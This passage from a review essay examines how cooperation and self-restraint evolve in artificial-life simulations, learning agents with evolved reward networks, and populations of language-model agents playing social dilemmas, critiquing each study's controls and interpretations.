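Goldsby and colleagues also traced how the division evolved. At first, some eligible cells did most of the damaging work. In their descendants, the cells that did this work later evolved to become ineligible. All the cells of an organism descended from one founder and shared a program that determined each cell's role. Cells used messages from other cells to select their roles in 29 of the 30 populations, and used their position in the organism in 12. The founding cells therefore carried the rules for becoming ineligible without following them, which Stevenson's fertile agents could not do.

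In a further experiment, each more complex operation did more damage than the last. Of the 27 populations that evolved specialised ineligible cells, 24 also evolved the most damaging operation. When Goldsby and colleagues blocked ineligibility, only 3 of 30 populations evolved that operation, and those 3 performed it less often. Stevenson's work on sterile agents still needs a control of this kind.

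The division of labour also made the organisms age faster. Late in life, the typical organism with specialised cells gathered resources at 18 per cent of its early rate, compared with 40 per cent for organisms that could not evolve such cells. Ageing here was a side effect of work that helped the organism reproduce sooner, whereas early death on Werfel's grid spread because it left food for relatives.

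Goldsby and colleagues then removed the blocking instruction from some cells in the evolved populations. Selection within organisms made these cells more common at first, because they could still found new organisms despite doing damaging work. But the organisms they founded passed on more damage to their own offspring, and selection between organisms eventually eliminated the altered cells.

The experiment shows that once groups reproduce as units, their members can evolve to give up reproduction for the group's benefit. It cannot explain how such groups first arise, because the researchers built in the competition between organisms, the single-celled start of each organism and the damage that work caused.

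## When interaction and reproduction draw on the same energy

On Stevenson's grid, an agent needed only a "reproduce" instruction to have offspring, because the simulation did the copying. *Tapes Together Strong* (Jha, Cicala and colleagues, 2026) removed this help. Its agents are programs that start as random code and can reproduce only if they evolve instructions that copy them. Everything a program does uses energy, including copying itself and stealing energy from others. In most of the experiments, the programs evolved to copy themselves and seldom steal, even when they met partners at random, which left more energy in the population. Selection between colonies cannot explain why stealing was rare, because there was only one population.

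### Earlier worlds of self-copying programs

*An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) introduced Tierra, a simulated computer in which programs compete for memory and processor time. Each run began with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could copy itself. Programs could read and run one another's code, but no program could write to another's block of memory. When the memory filled up, the system deleted programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most errors.

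Mutation soon produced 45-instruction parasites, which had lost their copying routine and ran a neighbour's instead. Other programs then evolved to take over the parasites' processor time and drove them extinct. This left a population of close relatives. Ray (1995, *social hyper-parasites*) explains that some of these evolved into programs that could copy themselves only when a similar program lay beside them in memory, because each relied on part of its neighbour's code. The cooperating programs were 24 per cent shorter than the original program, and Ray thinks they spread because of this saving. Ray (1995, *cheaters*) adds that 27-instruction programs eventually invaded by settling between two cooperating neighbours and capturing control as it passed from one to the other.

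Adami and Brown (1994), in *Evolutionary Learning in the 2D Artificial Life System "Avida"*, put similar programs on a grid, where each new copy replaced the oldest program in its immediate neighbourhood. Programs that performed tasks the experimenter chose, such as adding two numbers, received extra processor time and so copied themselves faster.

Tierra and Avida both start with a program that can already copy itself. Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) showed in *Computational Life* that this isn't necessary. They repeatedly joined random programs in pairs, ran each pair as one program and split it again. In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds, although nothing in the set-up rewarded copying. Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) found in *BFF* that random mutation can produce the first self-copying program at least as quickly,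 if it draws on a suitable mix of instructions. Pairing is still necessary for such programs to spread, because a program can multiply only by writing over others.

### Two programs on one tape

Jha and colleagues used 16,384 programs, each 32 bytes long, in a modified machine code for the Z80, an 8-bit microprocessor. Each program receives 24 units of energy per round and can store up to 255. In every round, the simulation pairs each program with another, joins the two into a 64-byte loop of memory called a tape, and runs both at once. Each program starts at its own first byte and can read or write anywhere on the tape. At the end of the round, the simulation cuts the tape in half and returns both halves to the population.

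A program reproduces by writing its own code over its partner's half of the tape. If it succeeds, both halves carry its code after the cut. The number of programs never changes, so every reproduction destroys another program.

Each instruction uses one unit of energy, even if it is invalid. Energy also determines speed. If the two programs hold E₁ and E₂ units, the probability that the first one executes the next instruction is

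E₁/(E₁ + E₂)

A program with 150 units therefore executes about three times as many instructions as a partner with 50, so it is more likely to finish copying first.

### Stealing as a prisoner's dilemma

The STEAL instruction takes energy from the partner, but some of it is lost. In the main experiments, the stealing program receives 80 per cent of what its partner loses, so a theft of 16 units brings in 12.8 and destroys 3.2.

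Suppose a program copies itself with 11 instructions, which is about as short as a hand-written copier can be. It receives 24 units of energy and spends 11, so it gains 13 if there is no theft. If each program steals at most once, a program's change in energy over the round is as follows.

| | Partner does not steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program does not steal | 24 − 11 = 13 | 13 − 16 = −3 |
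| Program steals | 13 + 12.8 = 25.8 | 13 + 12.8 − 16 = 9.8 |

Stealing adds 12.8 units whatever the partner does, but two programs that both steal gain 9.8 each, compared with 13 each if neither steals. This makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. The table omits the unit that the STEAL instruction uses, but including it would not change the ranking.

These payoffs are in energy, and more energy does not always mean more copies. When both programs hold 24 units, a theft of 16 raises the stealing program's chance of executing the next instruction from 50 to 82 per cent. When both hold 200, the same theft raises that chance only to 54 per cent, and the program has used a turn it could have spent copying.

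A new copy also keeps any energy left in the half it takes over. If a program steals 16 units from its partner just before overwriting it, the program gains 12.8 units and destroys 3.2 that its copy would have had. Leaving the energy alone is then better for the program's lineage, unless the program needs the extra speed to finish copying first.

Jha and colleagues published a step-by-step record of one encounter between a non-stealing program with 200 units of energy and a stealing program with 157. Two thefts put the stealing program ahead, 179 units to 165, but between them the non-stealing program overwrote the first STEAL instruction. When the stealing program looped back to run that instruction again, the altered code sent it to another instruction that halted it. The non-stealing program then copied all 32 of its bytes without interference, and the copy took over the stealing program's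 half, which still held 177 units. Preparing and making the copy had used 40 units, so the 11 in the payoff table is a best case.

### How common stealing became

In their main experiments, Jha and colleagues ran each setting ten times, for six million rounds per run, with random partners. Stealing fell to low levels at every fixed theft size they tried, and also when programs could evolve how much to take.

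They explain this mainly by starvation. Two programs with no savings start a round with 48 units between them. If each of a program's 11 copying steps also involves a theft of δ units, and it receives a fraction α of what it takes, every step removes 1 + (1 − α)δ units from the pair. The energy runs out before the copy is complete if

48 < 11 × [1 + (1 − α)δ]

With α at 0.8, this happens when δ is above 16.8. In an experiment without mutation, theft was indeed much rarer at 32 units than at 16, and stealing programs stayed below 20 per cent of the population. But Jha and colleagues gave a working copier to 1 per cent of the programs and, independently, a STEAL instruction to 1 per cent. Only about two of the 16,384 programs would have started with both, so stealing programs began at a disadvantage.

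A broader comparison covered six sizes of theft at four efficiencies, with ten runs of each combination. In these runs, STEAL took up only one byte, which made it easier to evolve and harder for mutation to break.

| Units per theft | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of stealing programs | 11% | 17% | 31% | 8% | 23% | 30% |

The share of stealing programs did not rise or fall steadily with the amount gained per theft. It was 21, 17, 21 and 20 per cent at efficiencies of 25, 50, 75 and 95 per cent. The correlation was weak (0.14) and accounts for about 2 per cent of the variation.

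This pattern is hard to reconcile with starvation as the main cause. According to the formula, at 25 per cent efficiency a program that steals at every step starves if it takes more than about 4.5 units at a time. At 95 per cent efficiency it starves only above 67 units, which is more than any theft in the comparison. If starvation were the main cause, stealing should have been much more common at 95 per cent efficiency, but it was not. The formula also assumes that programs have no savings, although they start each run with 255 units.

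"Suppressed" may also be too strong for these runs. About 12 per cent of random 32-byte programs contain a particular byte, and not all of those would run it, so an average share of 20 per cent is no lower than chance might produce. The comparison does show that stealing usually failed to take over, even when it was efficient.

Stealing could also be rare because it contributes nothing to copying, and a copier that fills its whole tape has no room for STEAL. *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) used similar Z80 programs, which were more likely to interact if they solved a mathematical task. The first copiers to spread filled all 32 bytes with copying instructions, which left no room for anything else, so the number of solved tasks fell. Later copiers needed only a few bytes, and task-solving recovered.

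Jha and colleagues tested whether energy affects the use of social instructions, in a version of the simulation that added a SHARE instruction for giving energy away. Programs interacted only with their neighbours and received no more free energy once they held 128 units. Either the richer program always ran first or the order was random. With random order, the stealing and sharing instructions stayed rare or made little difference to the energy in the system. When the richer program ran first and each theft was fixed at 16 units, stealing spread through a large part of the population in one version, while sharing dominated in another that charged each operation's energy to the half of the tape it used.

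So tying reproduction to energy can encourage stealing as well as discourage it. This version differs from the main experiments in too many ways to overturn their result. A better control would repeat the main experiments with both programs running at equal speed whatever their energy. If stealing were just as rare then, its effect on energy would not explain its rarity.

### Local partners, unequal energy and joint tasks

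With equal energy for every program, stealing was rare both in well-mixed populations and on a grid where programs met only their four nearest neighbours. The grid populations scored 2.8 standard deviations higher on higher-order entropy, a complexity measure from Agüera y Arcas and colleagues. It subtracts the compressed size of the code from the size expected from its byte frequencies. The measure is near zero for random bytes and high for many copies of one structured program, so a population can score higher just by becoming more uniform. The grid populations were also much more uniform, so their higher score does not establish that the individual programs were more sophisticated.

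Local pairing made a larger difference when some places supplied more energy than others. On the grid, efficient copiers appeared first in rich areas and later spread into poorer ones. In well-mixed populations, copiers stayed simple and energy stayed low. Jha and colleagues call this a collapse, though the number of programs stayed the same. Local populations ended with energy 9.0 standard deviations higher than well-mixed ones, and complexity 3.5 standard deviations higher.

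In another experiment, programs had to earn most of their energy by doing arithmetic. Each program received a number. The solo task was to add it to the program's constant, and the joint task was to add it to the partner's number. The rewards formed another prisoner's dilemma. Free energy went only to programs whose store had fallen below a threshold, such as a quarter of the maximum.

| | Partner solves joint task | Partner solves solo task |
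|---|---|---|
| Program solves joint task | 144 | 48 |
| Program solves solo task | 168 | 120 |

When the threshold was a quarter, the programs came to favour the joint task, and stealing rose temporarily and then declined. Pairs solved the joint task more often when partners were neighbours. As free energy became more plentiful, programs solved fewer tasks of either kind.

Programs can store at most 255 units, which weakens this dilemma. Ignoring what it spends during the round, a program that already holds more than 111 units reaches the maximum with a reward of either 144 or 168, so it gains almost nothing extra by choosing the solo task when its partner solves the joint one. The joint task also depended on easy access to the partner's number. When programs had to evolve their own way of passing the number on, joint solutions fell sharply and solo solutions rose.

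### Why the order of events matters

To find what causes cooperation, Jha and colleagues built a simpler model without machine code. It has 1,000 agents, each of which always cooperates or always defects. They meet at random and keep their energy between encounters. Two cooperators gain 2 units each, and two defectors lose 0.5 each. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gains 3.5 and the cooperator loses 2. In every encounter, one agent replaces the other's strategy with its own, and each agent's chance of doing so equals its share of the pair's energy. The model has three versions, which differ only in the order of events.

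| Order of events | Strategy that takes over |
|---|---|
| Interact, decide who replicates, replicate | Defection |
| Decide who replicates, interact, replicate | Cooperation |
| Decide who replicates, replicate, interact | Cooperation |

Suppose a cooperator and a defector each have 10 units of energy. If they interact before replication is decided, they end up with 8 and 13.5 units, and the defector then has a 63 per cent chance of replicating. If replication is decided first, each has a 50 per cent chance, and the defector's later gain does not affect it.

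The payoffs may explain why cooperators then do better than break even. Replication changes an agent's strategy but not its energy, so the winning strategy ends up with both agents' energy. The pair's total therefore matters more than either agent's own payoff. Two cooperators gain 4 units between them, a mixed pair gains 1.5, and two defectors lose 1, so cooperating adds 2.5 units to the total whatever the partner does. Strategies that cooperate accumulate more energy and win more of the later decisions.

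If replication comes before the interaction, one agent has already overwritten the other's strategy when they interact, so no defector can exploit a cooperator. The partners meet at random, but relatedness within the pair is 1 when they interact. Jha and colleagues describe their result as cooperation without assortment, which is true of how partners meet but not of the interaction that follows replication.

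The first ordering shows why energy loss alone is not enough to sustain cooperation. Mutual defection drains energy there too, but defectors still take over because they leave each mixed encounter with a larger share of the remaining energy. As in replicator dynamics, a strategy can spread while everyone's energy falls. Cooperation wins only if the loss reduces the defector's chances of replicating relative to the cooperator's.

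Jha and colleagues then let agents inherit the order of events along with their strategy. All three orders were equally common at the start, and the agent with more energy was more likely to impose its order. Cooperation took over when mutual defection reduced the agents' energy or left it unchanged. Even when two defectors gained 1 unit each, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population.

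The simple model shows that timing can reverse the outcome, but it is less certain that this applies to the Z80 programs. The programs' chances of running the next instruction change after every theft, which resembles the ordering in which defection wins. However, a program can avoid this by copying itself early, and the published encounter shows how a non-stealing program can win even after its partner has robbed it. It is still unknown which order evolved programs usually follow.

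### What cooperation means in this model

Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it does not execute STEAL while it replicates. They acknowledge that such a program still harms others by overwriting them when it reproduces, but they defend the term because energy left on the partner's tape remains available for later computation. But if the program overwrites its partner, that energy goes to the program's own copy, and the partner gains nothing.

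The population benefits when fewer programs steal, because less energy disappears. Selection can produce this collective benefit through individual advantage, since programs that copy themselves reliably replace those that waste time and energy on theft. Using the Price equation, one could also treat each pair as a small, short-lived group and attribute part of the result to selection between pairs, but stealing can become rare without one colony outcompeting another. The case also differs from restraint through local depletion, because theft cannot deplete the energy supply or shrink the population. Every program receives its energy each round however much others steal.

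Earlier models had already shown that limited resources can protect cooperators without memory, recognition or local pairing. In *Coexistence of cooperators and defectors in well mixed populations mediated by limiting resources*, Requejo and Camacho (2011) studied self-replicating individuals that receive resources from the environment. Defectors spend some of their own resources to steal from others. They eliminate cooperators when resources are unlimited, but when resources are limited, the payoffs change with the population and the two types can coexist stably. *Scarcity may promote cooperation in populations of simple agents* (Requejo, 2013) describes a threshold of scarcity below which cooperators survive. In the newer work, programs also have to evolve their own means of copying, which is built into these earlier models.

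Jha and colleagues note that they tested only a simplified prisoner's dilemma and one family of machine code, and that other instruction sets could change how much energy copying takes. Their mathematical argument replaces changing speeds or energy totals with fixed or average values, so it does not prove that stealing must fail in the full simulation. They had not released their code when the paper appeared.

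They also assumed that every program can read and change its partner's memory, and this assumption may matter most. In the published encounter, the non-stealing program won by overwriting the instruction that was draining it. Tierra's rule against writing in another program's memory would have blocked both that defence and this method of reproduction.

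## Learning agents and language-model agents that inherit motives or strategies

Most agents in the simulations described so far kept the same rules for life. Learning agents change their behaviour during their lives, and they can inherit a motive, a rule that determines which outcomes they learn to pursue. Language models can inherit a strategy written in words. These programs are trained on large amounts of text, including a great deal of human writing about fairness and sharing, so if a population of them cooperates, evolution may have contributed little to that cooperation.

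### Evolving the reward that agents learn from

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and repeats those that bring it reward. If the reward is the food it gathers, the agent tends to learn to strip a shared field. A two-speed design keeps this fast learning but lets the definition of reward evolve more slowly. Agents learn under one definition, and a program then copies the definitions whose holders scored well, with small random changes.

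Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018), in *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, applied this design to two five-player games. In Harvest, apples grow back faster where more apples remain nearby, and not at all where none do. In Cleanup, waste builds up in an aquifer and stops apples from growing, so an agent has to leave the orchard to clear it, which earns nothing. Agents can also tag each other, which takes one point from the tagger and 50 from the target.

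Each agent has a policy network, which chooses its actions, and in most versions a reward network. The policy network learns to maximise

r = r_E + u

where r_E is the agent's apples minus any tagging penalties, and u is the output of the reward network. The reward network receives a running total of each player's recent points, in which the weight of an apple halves about every 27 steps. Depending on its evolved settings, it can make other players' apples rewarding to the agent, or make it unrewarding to collect more than they do.

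The program chooses which networks to copy using a score that includes only r_E, so a reward network cannot raise the score just by producing a large u. The program also copies a successful agent's trained policy network, so new agents start with behaviour that others have already learned. *Habitats* (2026), a more recent two-speed system, instead gives every new reward program an untrained policy, so a new reward's success cannot come from its parent's training.

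Wang and colleagues tried two ways of passing on reward networks. Each individual network belonged to one agent and spread according to that agent's score. Shared networks formed a separate population. In each game, the program gave all five players the same shared network and scored it on the group's total points, but still scored each policy network on its own player's points. The program grouped players either at random or by assortative matching, which put together agents with similar levels of recent cooperation, measured, for example, by time spent cleaning.

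| Reward network | Matching | Group score in Cleanup | Group score in Harvest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Random | About 0 | About 400 |
| None | Assortative | No better | No better |
| Individual | Random | No better | Moderately higher |
| Individual | Assortative | Very high | Very high |
| Shared | Random | As high as with assortative matching | As high as with assortative matching |

A group scores 400 in Harvest if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Assortative matching alone did not raise the score, probably because agents that learned only from their own apples lost any inclination to hold back before selection could spread it.

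### Why a shared reward network moves selection towards the colony

Suppose a reward network makes its holder clean, and that by cleaning, the holder loses 10 apples but each of the five players, including the holder, gains 6. A single cleaner ends up 4 apples worse off than if nobody had cleaned, while the other four players each gain 6. Under individual scoring and random matching, the cleaner's reward network therefore becomes less common. If all five players have the network, each loses 10 apples and gains 30, so the group's total rises by 100.

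All the players in a game have the same reward network, so reward networks do not compete within the group. The group is like a colony of clones for this one inherited part, and the within-colony term of the Price equation is zero. Assortative matching approximates this by grouping cleaners with cleaners.

*Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) attributes the altruistic motives in the experiment to the coupling of group members' fitness. This explanation leaves out the assortative treatment, where such motives evolved although the program scored every agent on its own points. Wang and colleagues also introduced sharing and group scoring together, so their experiment cannot separate their effects. In the cleaning example, either would be enough. The gain would be 20 both for a shared network scored on one random player's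 apples and for an individual network scored on the group's total. The robot experiments tested relatedness and the level of scoring in all four combinations, which would be useful here too.

The policy networks remained under individual selection throughout. A policy that cleans a little less than its partners collects more apples and leaves more copies, so selection within the group still favoured free-riding. Learning from the shared reward evidently outweighed this pressure. The colony-level description therefore fits the motives better than the whole agents. Wang and colleagues note that their model departs from standard multilevel selection, because policy networks keep switching to different reward networks.

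The evolved motives differed between the games. In Cleanup, it was enough for agents to find other players' rewards rewarding. The Harvest networks had two components with opposite signs, which Wang and colleagues suggest may have helped prevent over-harvesting. In both games, agents knew exactly how many points everyone had received, which would make such motives easier to evolve than if they had to guess.

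*Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) proposes giving learning agents genotypes and a reward that increases with the success of genetically similar agents. Because the designer writes concern for relatives into the reward, experiments with these agents could test what behaviour this motive produces, but not whether it would evolve.

### Strategies that pass on as text

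Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, replaced random mutation with language models that read their predecessors' strategies and wrote their own. Twelve copies of one model each wrote a strategy for a donation game and started with 10 units. In each of 12 rounds, half the agents could give any part of their holdings to a partner, who received twice the amount. No two agents met twice, but a donor could see how much its partner had last given and how that partner's recipient had behaved before that.

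After each generation, the six agents with the most units survived. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then wrote modified versions of the strategies. New agents therefore inherited strategies, and the program scored each agent individually within a single group. The agents were told to maximise their units and that the best half would survive.

The gains from giving compound in this game. After 12 rounds, the average holding is 30,720 units if everyone always gives everything, but about 394 if everyone always gives half. Final holdings therefore exaggerate differences in how much agents give.

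Vallinder and Hughes did five runs of ten generations with each of three models. With Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, cooperation grew in three runs and failed in two. Holdings fell slightly in all five runs with OpenAI's GPT-4o, and several runs with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash improved before crashing. Letting donors spend units to destroy twice as many of a partner's units helped Claude's populations but hurt Gemini's. Gemini agents used this punishment in 14 per cent of encounters, compared with 0.06 per cent for Claude agents.

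The three successful Claude runs began with average donations of 50, 53 and 54 per cent, and the two failed runs began with 44 and 47 per cent. Vallinder and Hughes suggest that cooperation has to start above some threshold. Five runs are not much evidence for a threshold, but these differences were present before any selection.

### Selection or biased rewriting

Cooperation could also rise because a model tends to make strategies more generous when it rewrites them. Suppose that agents give 48 per cent on average, the surviving half give 50 per cent, and the newcomers give 54 per cent. The next generation then averages 52 per cent. Selection accounts for two percentage points of the rise and rewriting for the other two. In the Price equation, the change due to rewriting belongs to the term for copying errors, which here raise giving on average.

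Vallinder and Hughes saw signs of this. Claude's newcomers were often more generous than the survivors they learned from, while GPT-4o's were often less generous. Selection may also have contributed, since it favoured the more generous agents in six generations of Claude's best run and in two of GPT-4o's. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule out a cooperative bias in the rewriting. Doing so would require testing newcomers against a fixed population.

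In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave each of 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 its own written instructions. New agents with rewritten copies of a profitable agent's instructions replaced those that went bankrupt. The study had a suitable control, a neutral version in which the program chose both the agents to remove and the parents at random, but its agents did arithmetic and shared no resource.

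| | Correct answers at the start | Correct answers after 25 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% |
| Charges for the length of the output | 37% | 10% |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% |

The 29-percentage-point rise in the neutral version was not statistically significant over ten runs, but it was about half as large as the rise under fines. Without the neutral version, all of the improvement would have looked like selection. The fall to 10 per cent is stronger evidence of selection because rewriting seemed to push in the opposite direction. Nobody had told these agents how the market paid, so they could not have worked out the best strategy themselves.

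### Newer models and larger groups

Later studies do not give a simple ranking of models. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four newer models in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with selection and found GPT-5.4 Mini the most cooperative, whereas OpenAI's earlier model, GPT-4o, had come last in the donation game. Part of this reversal may come from the change of game, because in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents kept cooperating through 100 generations of a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect when a dilemma happens only once.

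Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied much larger populations in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini to write strategies with a collective or selfish attitude and turn them into code. They then simulated 512 users, who could copy the model and attitude of a user with a higher payoff. A user who did so received a new strategy of the same type, so only the choice of model and attitude was passed on. Users were scored on their individual payoffs. The three games were a public goods game, one with a shared stock that regrows, and one in which half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster.

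| | Collective users, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 11% | 65% | 4% |
| Shared stock | 56% | 19% | 91% | 15% |
| Disaster | 18% | 9% | 57% | 23% |

Welfare runs from 0 per cent for the worst possible group total to 100 per cent for the best. Mutation changed a user's attitude equally often in both directions, so without selection about half the users would be collective. Selection therefore worked against the collective attitude almost everywhere. The exception was the shared stock in groups of four, where 56 per cent of users were collective, only slightly more than half. Welfare was high there mainly because 84 per cent of users had switched to Gemini, whose collective and selfish strategies both preserved the stock in small groups.

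Willis and colleagues attribute the better results in small groups to group selection, because a group of four is more likely to consist entirely of cooperators. But group size also changed the individual's return from cooperating. In the public goods game, a contributed unit returned 0.5 to the giver in a group of four and only 0.03 in a group of 64. With the shared stock, each player earns 40 units over 20 rounds if all show restraint. By my calculation from the game's rules, a player that always takes the larger amount while the others hold back earns about 46 in a group of four and 79 in a group of 64. A greedy player in a small group suffers much more of the damage it does, so restraint depends less on selection between groups.

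Gupta, Zhong and colleagues, in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, also had language models share a renewable resource, but did not tell them how their harvests affected later payoffs. They wanted to avoid a test that models could pass by repeating what they had learned in training. Agents saw how other agents had fared, could punish them, and voted on a written norm that carried over to the next round.

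Groups lasted 16.2 rounds on average with neither the vote nor information about successful peers, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only the vote. The shared norm therefore helped more than learning from high earners did. Agents chose the norm by voting and groups did not compete, so selection between colonies, which spread institutions among Zandee's coloured groups, played no part. The model that agents ran on affected their final norms more than whether they started with altruistic or selfish ones.

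### Paying to prevent a disaster that cannot happen

In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether language models cooperate because of what is at stake. Six players start with 40 units each and contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions reach a total of 120, each player keeps their remaining units. Otherwise, a catastrophe destroys all those units with probability p.

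If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20 units, compared with an average of 40(1 − p) if nobody contributes. Contributing is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half. When p is zero, a contribution reduces the player's own payoff and helps nobody, so neither caution nor concern for the group can explain it.

Six copies of each model played together at 11 levels of risk. Huynh and colleagues also changed the prompt. In one version, they removed moral language and told each player that only its own final payoff mattered.

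| Average units contributed | Standard prompt, no risk | Standard prompt, average of 10% and 90% risk | Own payoff only, no risk | Own payoff only, 10% risk | Own payoff only, 90% risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 19.9 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
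| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 35.1 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

With the standard prompt, four of the five models paid to prevent a disaster even when its risk was zero. Removing the moral language alone made little difference, but stating the goal stopped most of these payments. Even with the goal stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and an equal share at high risk. Strong risk aversion could explain why Claude and Gemini still paid at 10 per cent risk, but not why they had paid at zero risk.

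Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna usually answered correctly when asked separately whether contributing or keeping earned more on average, yet they kept contributing about the same amount. In games with scripted partners, Qwen and Grok kept contributing after the outcome was already settled. The models did respond to their partners in some ways, and GPT-5.6 Luna, for example, contributed only 10.5 units alongside five copies of the generous Grok. "Without adaptation" therefore describes their response to risk better than their response to other players.

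### When the comparison is with neighbours

Huynh and colleagues then used the payoffs from mixed groups to calculate which model would spread if agents copied others with higher payoffs. In this calculation, an agent inherits the model it runs on, and its score is its own payoff.

In a population of six, everyone plays in the same group, and an agent that contributes less always does better than the others. Selection favoured Qwen, which often skipped its last contribution. At 90 per cent risk, groups reached the target 47 per cent of the time when their models were drawn in the proportions selection produced, compared with 76 per cent when models were chosen at random. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection instead favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk.

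If five Gemini agents contribute 20 units each and one Qwen agent contributes 18, the group falls two units short. At 90 per cent risk, each Gemini agent then keeps 2.0 units on average and the Qwen agent keeps 2.2. The Qwen agent does better than the rest of its group, but agents in an all-Gemini group keep 20 each. Those agents affect the result only if both groups belong to the same population. Wilson describes this effect of a common population, which can favour contributors even though the program never scores a group.

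### Separating selection from training

Wang and colleagues' agents had not learned from human text, and without reward networks they did badly in both games. The comparison with individual networks under random matching is therefore good evidence that the structure of selection produced the cooperative motives. In Huynh's experiment, by contrast, the models contributed at zero risk before any selection took place, so selection can't explain those contributions.

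Selection can also preserve or destroy cooperation that came from training. Celiktemel and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection Promotes Prosocial Prompts in Populations of LLM Agents*, let agents' written instructions evolve. According to Huynh and colleagues, the instructions collapsed into defection under individual selection and stayed prosocial under group selection. Even if group selection keeps instructions prosocial, it may not be able to make selfish ones prosocial.

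An experiment could test this by starting every population with selfish strategies and using the same model to rewrite them. It would have three versions, with survivors chosen at random, by individual score or by group score. If cooperation rose equally in all three, the model's rewriting would explain it. If cooperation rose only when survivors were chosen by group score, selection between groups would be the better explanation. Repeating the runs in a game where cooperating helps nobody would show whether the agents had evolved a response to the dilemma or only a general habit of giving.
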